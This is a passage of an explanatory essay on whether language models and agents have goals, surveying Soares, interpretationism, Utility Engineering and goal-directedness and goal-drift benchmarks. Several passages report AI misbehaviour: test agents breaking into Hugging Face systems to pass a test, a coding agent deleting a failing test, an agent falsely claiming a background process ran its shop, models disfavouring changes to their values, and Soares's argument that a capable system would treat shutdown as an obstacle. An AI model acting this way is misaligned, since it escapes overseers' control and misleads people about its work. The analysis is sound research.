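Patel largely accepts this complaint. He notes that a reward at the end of an episode carries only a small, fixed amount of information, even if the episode lasted tens of thousands of tokens, and that animals learn far more from what they observe. But he doubts that this requires starting again without language models, since they already learn something from the text in their context and might one day fine-tune themselves when that text grows too long. For a single job, the text may be enough. An agent that has read "this client hates pop-ups" can act on it without changing its weights, as long as the note is still in its context.

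### Soares's argument from long tasks

Sutton argues that language models lack intelligence because they lack goals, whereas Nate Soares (2023) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, infers goals from competence. Soares was responding to people who asked when those who had expected AI systems to act like agents would admit that language models didn't seem to want anything. He answered that the models were also still bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that this was more or less the same fact as their apparent lack of wants.

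He defines wanting by behaviour alone. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to say so of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, even if we knew nothing about its insides.

Soares argues that a long task in a complicated world will run into obstacles nobody foresaw, so no plan made at the start will work unchanged to the end. To finish, the system has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and return to the same target. If it switched to a new target at every obstacle, it would rarely reach the original one. A system that reliably finishes long tasks must therefore keep returning to its target, which is what Soares means by wanting.

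The longer a task is, the more an agent needs to recover from obstacles to finish it. Suppose a task has 500 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of an obstacle. An agent that never recovers from an obstacle finishes about 0.7 per cent of the time (0.99^500). An agent that gets past 95 per cent of obstacles finishes about 78 per cent of the time.

Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the system was trained on or asked to pursue. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they came to want good meals and admiring friends instead, as their invention of birth control showed. A very capable system that had picked up the wrong target in this way would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

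Paul Christiano, who had also disputed Turner's claim about reward, objected in the comments that this argument shifts between two senses of wanting. A language model told to achieve X will propose ways around whatever stands in the way of X, and if it is then told to achieve Y, it will do the same for Y. Whoever writes the prompt controls what the model wants, while the usual arguments about dangerous AI depend on wants that people can't control. Another commenter replied that a want somebody can change is still a want, and that Soares had claimed a correlation only with wanting, not with hidden or uncontrollable wanting. That reply seems correct on the narrow point, but it leaves the warning about shutdown without support.

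Other comments explain how a pursuit could be strong and still end with the task. One compares some human goals to a business that makes apple pies. The business forms when pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't. It will overcome most obstacles while pies still make money, but it doesn't try to keep itself going forever. Another comment describes a six-month project on which a person rates the AI's work one hour at a time. The AI might care only about the next rating. The project could still reach its end because the person rating the work has that end in view, so the persistence would belong more to the whole arrangement than to the model.

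Agents have since supplied some of the evidence that was missing in 2023. By late 2026 they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. During such jobs commands fail, libraries turn out to be missing and the first attempt seldom passes the tests, so an agent that finishes has nearly always worked around several obstacles and returned to the task. This supports Soares's claim that long tasks are linked to wanting, in his behavioural sense. It also counts against Sutton's general denial that language models have goals, at least by the definition in his 2016 essay.

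Completing a task does not show whether an agent's goal was borrowed from the prompt or lasts beyond the task, because the agent would complete it in either case. The same agent can work just as stubbornly on a different request the next day, as Christiano's account predicts. A better test would be to change or withdraw the request halfway through and see whether the agent drops the original goal. One commenter predicted in 2023 that AI systems would manage long tasks without any general goal-directedness across situations, and gave an 85 per cent chance that they could do so while remaining basically as "tool-like" as GPT-4. Another pointed out that nobody knew how to measure that. AI systems can now manage long tasks, but without such a measure nobody can tell whether the prediction was right.

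One reassurance from 2023 has weakened. A commenter argued that people understood where language-model agents' persistence came from, because people had written the prompts and surrounding programs that kept the agents on course. The commenter allowed that this would stop being true if most of an agent's power came from reinforcement learning. Developers now train agents with reinforcement learning, so at least part of the persistence probably lies in the weights rather than in anything people wrote.

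Users want agents to persist, since an agent that gives up at the first error message is of little use. But persistence also makes a misunderstanding more harmful. An agent that gets past every obstacle will get into a locked folder, and it may do so whether the lock was a fault or the owner meant to keep it out.

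## Whether ChatGPT wants anything

The CoinRun agent did much the same thing in every level, so researchers had an obvious guess about its goal. ChatGPT writes a cover letter for one user and a villain's speech for another, and it will argue for a tax in one conversation and against it in the next, so a list of what it does won't reveal what it wants, if it wants anything. Asking it doesn't help much either, because its developers train it in how to answer questions about itself. Philosophers disagree about whether ChatGPT wants anything largely because they disagree about what it takes to want something, and the relevant evidence is different for each account.

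### Wanting as a pattern in behaviour

Soares's definition of wanting, which ignores what is inside a system, resembles an older philosophical view called *interpretationism*. Donald Davidson developed one version by asking how we could understand a stranger who speaks an unknown language. We would have to work out what the stranger means, believes and wants all at once, and we could do so only by assuming that most of it makes sense. In Daniel Dennett's version, we take the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict what it will do by supposing that it has certain beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them.

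In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the claim that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They consider this view because it would explain how a language model can use a new name to refer to a new thing, which a photocopier cannot do. They stress that having beliefs, desires and intentions in this sense doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that even very simple creatures might qualify.

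To apply the definition to ChatGPT, we have to compare hypotheses about what it wants. Suppose someone mentions a peanut allergy and a few messages later asks for a satay recipe. If ChatGPT wants to help this person, it should replace the peanuts or at least warn about them. If it wants to continue the text as a typical web page would, it should give the usual recipe, peanuts included. Post-training has made the first prediction much more accurate. But ChatGPT would also warn about the peanuts if it wanted to please the user. If the same person asks for an opinion on a bad poem, a wish to help should lead to criticism and a wish to please should lead to praise. As with the coin and the wall, we can only tell the hypotheses apart in cases where they predict different behaviour. If there were no such cases, an interpretationist would say there was nothing more to find out about what ChatGPT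 really wanted.

An obvious objection is that this view attributes wants too easily, since even a thermostat would seem to want a warm room. Interpretationists can reply that attributing wants to a system is justified only if it explains more than a simple mechanical account does, which it clearly does for ChatGPT. A harder case is an imaginary machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and merely looks it up. Its behaviour would perfectly fit the hypothesis that it has wants, yet most people would deny that it wanted anything.

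Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act, not only for behaviour consistent with wanting something. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state represent something. Some say, for example, that it must carry information about the thing, and others that the relations among a system's states must mirror relations in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each of the main theories. But a map represents a city without wanting anything, so whether ChatGPT has wants depends mostly on its dispositions. An ordinary conversation tells us little about these, because it seldom shows what ChatGPT would do if its first way of bringing something about were blocked.

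The philosopher Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation and Agency* that behavioural accounts of goals require some coherence, since we could not infer goals from behaviour that kept undoing itself. Accounts based on internal representations don't guarantee this coherence. A system might represent two goals and calculate expertly how to reach each one, yet keep undoing its own work. Shea therefore argues that an agent also needs mechanisms that weigh its goals against one another in a fairly stable way. He gives the example of someone who holds back at a buffet because friends would think less of a glutton. Researchers can test whether a model's preferences are stable enough to meet this requirement.

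### The model and the character it plays

Before testing ChatGPT's preferences, we need to decide whose preferences they would be. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a model trained to predict text is best understood as a simulator of the people and assistants who appear in its text. The simulator need not share their goals, much as the laws of physics don't share the goals of the animals that obey them. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds similarly proposed in *Role play with large language models* (2023) that a chatbot plays the part of a helpful assistant without having the assistant's beliefs and wishes.

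One of their examples is twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start and answers questions about it. A chatbot can say that it has picked one and give consistent answers, but if the user regenerates its final message, it may name a different object that fits the same answers, because it had never settled on one. They describe the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which the conversation gradually narrows.

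A goal that shows up in a model's output might belong to the character it is playing rather than to the model. Suppose a prompt asks a model that plays strong chess to play as a nervous beginner. The beginner is trying to win, but the model may pass up a winning move because a beginner would miss it. Winning is then the character's goal, and the model's own goal, if it has one, is something like portraying the beginner well. We can look for the difference by changing the character and keeping the situation the same. A goal that comes and goes with the character belongs to the character, while one that appears in the beginner, the villain and the helpful assistant alike is better evidence about the model, especially if it makes the portrayal worse.

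That test is less clear-cut than it sounds, because post-training makes one character, the assistant, appear in nearly every conversation, and it does so by changing the same weights that produce all the others. A tendency to flatter users, for example, may have begun as part of the assistant and spread to other roles. Reinforcement learning on outcomes complicates the test further, because it rewards finishing the task, whichever character the model was playing.

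In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) treats conversation with a chatbot as a kind of make-believe. On this view, "ChatGPT wants to help me" would be true in the way "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is true. But Mallory also notes that chatbots already give people vital health information and that it may sometimes be better to trust them than another person, so the make-believe has effects outside the story. The effects are more direct when an agent has access to someone's files, because a folder deleted by its character is actually deleted. The distinction between character and model still helps to predict when a goal will disappear, for instance when a long job pushes the original instructions out of the context.

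### Forced choices between 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether models' stated preferences are coherent. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 18 open models and 5 proprietary ones two descriptions at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, they didn't ask about every pair and instead used a procedure to choose the comparisons likely to be most informative.

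A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so the researchers repeated the questions and recorded how often it chose each outcome. They then assumed that an outcome's *utility*, or worth to the model, varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$. This gives the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$:

$$\Pr(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(d), \qquad d = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

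Here $d$ is the gap between the two means relative to how much the utilities vary, and $\Phi$ uses the bell curve to convert $d$ into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ about 84 per cent of the time. If both variances are 2, this falls to 69 per cent. A computer searches for the means and variances that best match the recorded choices. If one set of these values also predicts choices left out of the search, the preferences form something like a single ranking.

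This worked better in larger models. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$. Tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples.

A lack of cycles is weak evidence that a model wants anything, however, because a program that always preferred whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would have no cycles either. Such a program would fail other tests that Mazeika and colleagues ran. Larger models came closer to rating a gamble at the average value they gave its possible results, weighted by probability. This held even when the prompt gave no probabilities. For example, the value a model put on a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 roughly matched the average of its values for the individual candidates, weighted by their chances. The researchers also wrote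 20 small scenarios in which one starting position led to a good ending more often than another, say 70 per cent of the time instead of 20. Larger models tended to value the starting positions according to where they led. The pattern disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities.

But a model that answered every question as it expected a thoughtful, well-informed person to answer might have few cycles in its preferences and value a good start as a means to a good ending. More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across families, and the researchers suspect that this is because their pretraining data overlap. We therefore can't tell from these results whether the preferences belong to the model or to the assistant it plays. Repeating the questions with several assigned characters would be a natural way to find out.

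#### How much depends on the question

The researchers accept that answers can vary with framing. To control for the order of the options, they asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers. Pooling keeps a habit of answering "A" from being mistaken for a preference, but it also makes a model that always answers "A" look the same as an indifferent one. It doesn't control for other changes in wording. The ranking might well change if the question asked which outcome was better for humanity, or if the model could decline to choose.

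In the most widely noticed finding, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also say that the same model, when asked directly, may deny preferring one country's people to another's. They take the choices to reveal values that the direct answer hides. An interpretationist would want a hypothesis that explains both the choices and the denial, and "it values Japanese lives ten times as much" explains only the choices.

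The size of the figure also depends on the method. The researchers fitted each country's lives to a curve, $U(N) = a \ln N + b$, where $N$ is the number of lives. If two countries share the same $a$, the model would exchange their lives at a rate of $e^{\Delta b / a}$, where $\Delta b$ is the difference between their values of $b$. A difference of 1.15 gives a rate of about 3 when $a$ is 1 and about 10 when $a$ is 0.5. A small $a$ means that the number of lives has little effect on $U$. Some dramatic exchange rates could therefore come from a mild preference between countries combined with indifference to numbers, which is a separate fault.

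#### From answers to actions

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so the network contains information about the ranking. This evidence is incomplete by the standard of the maze and Sokoban experiments, because nobody edited that information to see whether the choices changed. The researchers did retrain a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in scenarios it had not trained on. This shows that training can change the preferences, but not that the information the probes detected produces them.

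One experiment came closer to testing behaviour by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance when there are many options, but the model gives up nothing by naming a painting. The same caution applies to the finding that larger models chose against futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. The researchers say this does not show models resisting changes to their values. Forced choices can't show whether such a preference would ever make an agent do a task differently, which is what someone handing over the task needs to know.

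### Purposes from outside

Even if ChatGPT had coherent preferences that guided its actions, its goals might not be its own. *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own* (Shea, 2026) announces a paper on this question in the journal *Mind & Language*. Shea agrees that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers, which are merely links in a causal chain. But he argues that those purposes are currently imposed from outside, whereas living things have their own.

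In Shea's account, a system's purpose is its own when it arises "in synergy with goal-directed behaviour", as purposes do in nature. A foraging animal plausibly illustrates this, because its search for food serves its purpose and also keeps it alive to continue searching. ChatGPT gains nothing comparable from writing a good cover letter. Shea thinks AI systems could also come to meet this condition, and he already sees tiny hints of movement in that direction. He would rather developers built increasingly powerful tools instead, so that purposes continued to come only from living things.

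In *Do AI agents have minds?* (Information Age, 2026), the philosopher Tom Cochrane writes that AI agents form unexpected sub-goals, but that these mean nothing apart from the aims people set, just as dodging a defender means nothing unless someone is trying to score. He argues that living things can generate goals independently because their mental activity develops out of the processes that keep rebuilding their bodies.

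Goal misgeneralisation is a problem for the simplest version of this view, on which a purpose imposed from outside must be one that somebody chose. Nobody chose "go right" as the CoinRun agent's goal, and going right was no longer a means of reaching the coin once the coin had moved. Shea anticipates such cases, saying that the difference remains even when AI systems pursue goals at odds with ours. He must therefore mean that outsiders control the process that produces and sustains the goals, whether or not they intended the result.

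Sheepdogs are a possible counterexample to that answer. Shepherds bred them for herding over many generations and decided which dogs would have puppies, yet it would be odd to say that a sheepdog has no purposes of its own. A defender of Shea's view could reply that the dog also eats, rests and avoids danger, and that its survival depends on doing so. A language model's survival depends on its developers, who may keep or retire it for reasons unrelated to what it was trying to do. This reply seems fair for today's chatbots, but it would be less convincing for an agent that earned the money for its own servers and stopped running when it failed.

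Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, make a similar distinction for engineers. They call a system *agentic* if its competence comes from workflows people built around it, and *agentive* if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning arise within the system. They think only agentive systems have genuine agency. Shea sees a reason for restraint here, but Xing, Deng and Hou propose a design in which all five would arise within the system, under human oversight.

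Whether an agent wants anything doesn't determine how well it does a job. The question matters more for deciding who is responsible and whether we could owe the system anything.

### The dispute over "wanted"

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get a passing score. In late August, Dwarkesh Patel published an account of what the agents felt, assumed and "desperately wanted". Anil Seth, who studies consciousness at the University of Sussex, called the account dangerously misleading. Gary Marcus reprinted the core of Seth's objection in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026).

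Seth wrote that agents experience nothing, so no time can feel long to them, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. He also denied that they want things or work things out, writing that they follow their code just as water runs down a slope. He has good grounds for denying felt time, since nothing the agents did gives Patel evidence of it. But he treats wanting as if it required experience, and interpretationists deny that it does. The comparison with water is also weak, because water that runs into a hollow stays there even if there is lower ground just over the rim. An agent will often do the equivalent of climbing out, such as spending an hour on a debugging tool that brings it no closer to the result until the tool works.

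Seth's practical reasons hold up better. He worries that this language draws attention away from the lax safeguards that let the agents out, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights. The worry about misunderstanding doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. Kolen Cheung's October 2026 blog post *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means* gives a good example of how comparing agents with people can mislead. A person wouldn't go to such lengths over a silly test, so someone might conclude that an agent wouldn't either.

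Cheung favours a narrower use of the word and quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who defines wanting as "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Gowers puts the probability that AI has wants in this sense at "basically 100%". That seems right, but the definition is so easy to satisfy that it gives us little idea what to expect. Gowers separately asks whether an AI would want to kill us and whether it could, and most of the uncertainty must be about those questions.

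Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, reports opposite concerns from two philosophers at Google DeepMind. Atoosa Kasirzadeh asked safety researchers to drop loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing", while Henry Shevlin warned that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more passive and less clever than they are. Sean Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, defends human terms only as a way to predict what agents will do. We say that Amazon "wants" something without supposing that the company has feelings, he argues, and treating agents as broadly human-like explains both their cooperation and their quarrels without a separate theory for each. He admits that algorithms and training data could also explain the same facts. But he claims that human terms lead to better predictions, and explaining one incident after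 it has happened is a poor test of that.

Salvaggio (2026), in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of 'Radical Intentionalists'*, draws on Dennett's intentional stance and his *design stance*, which predicts what a system will do from what its makers built it for. Salvaggio says he often asks what a model is trying to do and finds the question useful. He objects to people in the industry who treat it as the only question worth asking, because that moves accountability from the company that designed the system to the system itself. He also criticizes people who use only the design stance, since they may treat a model as fully predictable or its words as meaningless, although text that runs a program affects the world whether or not anyone intended it.

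Both stances are useful when a delegated task goes wrong. Suppose a coding agent makes a failing test pass by deleting the test. A user who describes the agent as trying to get the tests to pass can predict that it will do this again wherever it can edit the tests. A user who takes the design stance looks at the developers, who rewarded passing tests, and at whoever gave the agent permission to edit them. A user who considers only what the agent wanted may write a stricter instruction and leave the permission in place.

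## Block towers and stock trading: tests of how well models pursue a given goal

People who delegate a task care how hard the model works towards the given goal and whether it keeps going, even if they don't care whether it wants anything. A task score alone doesn't measure effort or persistence. In *StoreBench* (2026), a test in which a model runs a simulated shop for 365 days, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 0.496, while the best models came close to 1. In four of its nine attempts, it asserted that a background process was running the shop, waited instead of acting, and scored about 0.1. In the other five it averaged 0.799, so it could run the shop fairly well when it tried.

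A low score can also mislead because, as Arghal and colleagues note, an agent that keeps failing may have the goal but lack the ability. To separate ability from effort, we need to estimate what the model could have achieved with its full ability.

### Building towers from blocks

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to make this estimate. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it by

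$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $R$ is an average return on the task. $R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's return, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of a policy that acts at random, and $R_{\text{best}}$ is the highest return that any policy with the model's relevant abilities could achieve. A score of 0 means the model did no better than chance, and a score of 1 means it made full use of its abilities. A score above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated those abilities.

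For example, suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high, and the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm high, so random choices average 16. Suppose also that a model measures blocks well enough to average 17.8 cm if it takes care, but its towers average only 17 cm. Its score is (17 − 16) / (17.8 − 16), or about 0.56. A model that measures badly might average only 17 cm even with full care. If its towers also average 17 cm, it scores 1.

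The researchers estimated $R_{\text{best}}$ by testing each ability separately. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and a model could measure them as often as it liked. Each reading contained a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, the standard deviation is 1 cm for a single reading and half a centimetre for the average of four. In a separate test, the model only had to report one block's height, and the researchers recorded its errors. A simulation then took the blocks from a real attempt at the tower task, added one of these recorded errors to each true height, and picked the two blocks that now seemed tallest. The average height of 10,000 such towers is an estimate of what the model would have achieved if it had measured as carefully as it did in the separate test.

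They used this approach for four tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible | Thinking of arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
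| Plan and execute | Work out the same division, then build it move by move | The same three, plus building a requested arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, work out the division and build it | All of the above |

Plan and execute also included interruptions. Each move had a 20 per cent chance of turning into a random one, and each update had a 20 per cent chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

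In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short in information gathering and the combined task, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the other models fell clearly short on at least one task. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, for example, were almost perfect at building a requested arrangement when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models on the plan-and-execute task, which lowered their scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on that task, but scored highly because they built just as well there as in the separate building test.

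The models' most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It took no more, and the tower it built was not the best one available. The model had stated what it ought to do, so the failure did not come from misunderstanding the task.

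The larger tasks also involve more text, which might have made the models worse at measuring. To check this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the separate tests one after another in a single conversation at least as long as the full task's. The models generally did better than in the full task, so length can't fully explain their worse results there, although it did make Gemini 1.5 Flash perform worse in some cases.

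The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test of whether models would rebuild a 15-block tower that collapsed partway through. Goal-directedness may therefore be a fairly stable trait of a model, but all of these tests involved blocks.

Encouragement helped only a little. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" in information gathering, its towers improved but were still much worse than its measuring ability should have allowed. When they told it that its answer didn't matter, its towers got worse, especially with five blocks. A user who wants careful work may do better to ask for five readings of every block than to ask for more effort.

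The method's scores will be too high if a model is also careless in the separate tests. The model will then seem less able than it is, so its performance on the full task will look closer to its best. Ability also depends on the format in which a model receives the task. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, had models bargain with a simulated seller without changing the models' weights or goals. In one condition, the model's remarks went out as tool calls, the format in which agents issue commands, and the seller's replies came back as results, while the model's earlier reasoning stayed in the context. The buyer's margin, which is 0 at the midpoint between the two sides' target prices and 1 at the buyer's target, rose from 0.51 to 0.73 for Qwen3.8-Flash and from 0.38 to 0.51 for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. An estimate of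 what a model can do may therefore hold only for the format used in the test.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt. Developers may train models to give short answers and finish promptly. A model that measures each block once could be following that training, though the person who asked for the tallest tower still gets a shorter one.

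### How well a goal predicts an agent's choices

A year earlier, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, had proposed a measure based on prediction. It compares how well we can predict an agent's choices if we suppose that it pursues a certain goal with how well we can predict them if we suppose that it chooses at random. An agent can pursue a goal with more or less skill, so they consider every level of success. For each level, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For a single choice, this policy has the form

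$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d', s]}},$$

where $s$ is the situation, $d$ is a possible choice and $U$ is how much the outcome is worth under the supposed goal. If $\beta$ is 0 the policy is random, and as $\beta$ grows it picks the best option more and more reliably. The score uses the $\beta$ that predicts the agent best:

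$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right].$$

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and $n$ is the number of options. If the agent makes several decisions, the score adds them up.

MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that can go left or right to find cheese, which is equivalent to a choice between two doors. Suppose an agent picks the rewarded door 80 per cent of the time, and $U$ is 1 for the reward and −1 for the empty room. The best prediction gives the rewarded door a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to $\beta = \ln 2$. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. Predicting at random gives ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The score is the difference, about 0.19 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). It also equals ln 2 minus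 the entropy of the agent's choices.

An agent that always finds the reward scores 0.69, the maximum for two doors, and one that tosses a coin scores 0. An agent that finds the reward only 20 per cent of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that finds it 80 per cent of the time. This is because $\beta$ can be negative, so assuming that the first agent avoids the reward predicts its choices as well as assuming that the second seeks it. The score therefore measures how strongly an agent's choices depend on the goal, but not whether the agent seeks or avoids it.

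Everitt's measure would give the 80 per cent agent a score of (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 if the agent can always tell which door hides the reward, and 1 if it can tell only 80 per cent of the time. MacDermott's measure gives 0.19 in both cases if the observer records only where the reward was and which door the agent chose. But if the agent follows a scent that comes from the rewarded door 80 per cent of the time, and the observer also records the scent, every choice becomes predictable and the score rises to 0.69.

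The score is also lower when a goal is easier to reach. MacDermott and colleagues tested agents in a 4-by-10 grid beside a cliff, and enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The agents played perfectly each time, but their scores fell because more possible policies reach a larger target. Success at an easy task is therefore weak evidence that a system is pursuing the goal.

This measure is harder to apply to a language model. Any system that always responds the same way is perfectly predictable if we assume its goal is to produce exactly those responses, so scoring a model against its own text would reveal little. An observer has to choose an outcome outside the model, such as whether a program runs, and be able to run other policies in the same environment. The researchers had done this only in small grids.

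### What behaviour leaves open

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, which argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, tests MacDermott's definition with several strange mazes. In a maze without cheese, all behaviour is equally good at getting cheese, so nothing the mouse does could show that it is looking for some, and MacDermott's measure gives 0. The paper objects that 0 is also the highest possible score in that maze, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. This objection seems weak, because MacDermott and colleagues present the score as a measure of evidence, and the mouse's behaviour in this maze provides none.

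A more serious objection is that the same actions fit many goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might be after that piece, any cheese, or anything that relieves its hunger. In the block tests, a model that measures each block once does badly if the goal is to build the tallest tower, but very well if the goal is to build a fairly tall tower quickly. Everitt's score therefore measures how well a model pursues the goal that the researchers wrote down. It is limited evidence about the model's own aims, but it is what a user who sets the same goal needs to know.

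In another of the paper's examples, two mice compete for one piece of cheese. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might have a poor sense of smell or might be trying to mislead its rival. Telling which is true would require modeling what each mouse expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The paper recommends watching agents interact in realistic simulations instead. That would also suit coding agents that work in teams, although someone would still have to decide what counts as success.

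Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that we may be unable to predict an agent even if we know its goal and it pursues that goal perfectly. What it does also depends on its beliefs about the world, and different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour until circumstances change. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, called A and B here. It has learned exactly how often each one works, and how the results vary with patients' blood pressure. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a certain level. The researchers describe two sets of beliefs, both of which fit everything the AI has seen. Working through their equations gives these success rates:

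| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Seen so far, under either set of beliefs | 40% | 60% |
| Taking the drug, under one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% |
| Taking the drug, under the other set | 80% | 40% |

Either set of beliefs would lead the AI to prefer B for the patients seen so far. For patients on the drug, one set leads it to keep choosing B and the other to switch to A. Nobody could tell from its past prescriptions which it will do.

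Bellot and colleagues also prove when we can rule out in advance that an agent will make a particular choice. This is easier if the new circumstances were common in the earlier cases, or if the agent has learned accurately how several different environments work. If we know only that something has changed, we can't rule out any choice. Predictions also become less certain when an agent has learned a substitute for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did, but they can still be informative if the substitute and the goal usually coincide. Someone who has watched an agent complete fifty jobs can therefore predict the next one better if the fifty were varied. Looking inside the model might narrow the possibilities further.

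### A fund manager under pressure

The tower tasks were short, and the prompt contained only one goal. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents keep to a goal over a long session in which other goals compete with it. The paper defines *goal drift* as an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal.

Each agent managed investments for a fictional firm, Apex Capital. The agent's system prompt set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. At each step, which represented three months, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell shares. The researchers had sorted the shares into one group suited to profit and another suited to low emissions, so each purchase showed which goal the agent was pursuing.

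In one version, the agent faced 30 quarters of pressure to adopt the other goal. It received news about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy investors and distracting technical questions. Once it had begun to drift, it also received articles praising the new strategy. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal. In another version, the researchers instructed the agent in the system prompt to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions later. The agent had to notice when the fund reached a certain size and switch to cutting emissions. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers scored the ten quarters that followed. They also combined the two versions.

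To calculate drift, they took the share of its available money that an agent invested in line with its goal, $\phi_e$, and compared it with the same share in a run without pressure or a switch, $\phi_b$:

$$\mathrm{GD}_{\text{actions}} = \max(0,\; \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

For example, an agent that invests 80 per cent of its money correctly in the undisturbed run and 60 per cent under pressure has a drift of 0.2. A separate score measures inaction, which is when the agent keeps shares it should have sold after the switch.

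Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, pressure caused drift of 0.51 to 0.93 in agents told to maximise profit and 0.25 to 0.37 in agents told to minimise emissions. The drift nearly disappeared when the prompt added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should completely ignore the other goal.

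This stronger wording was not enough when agents had to switch goals. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of seeking profit, or about 18,000 tokens. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never had a drift score above 0 for its purchases, even after 64 quarters and about 90,000 tokens. The paper describes this as nearly perfect adherence for more than 100,000 tokens in its hardest setting, but that is true only of the model's purchases. After the longest profit phase, with pressure added, its inaction score was 0.72, meaning most of its portfolio was still in shares it should have sold.

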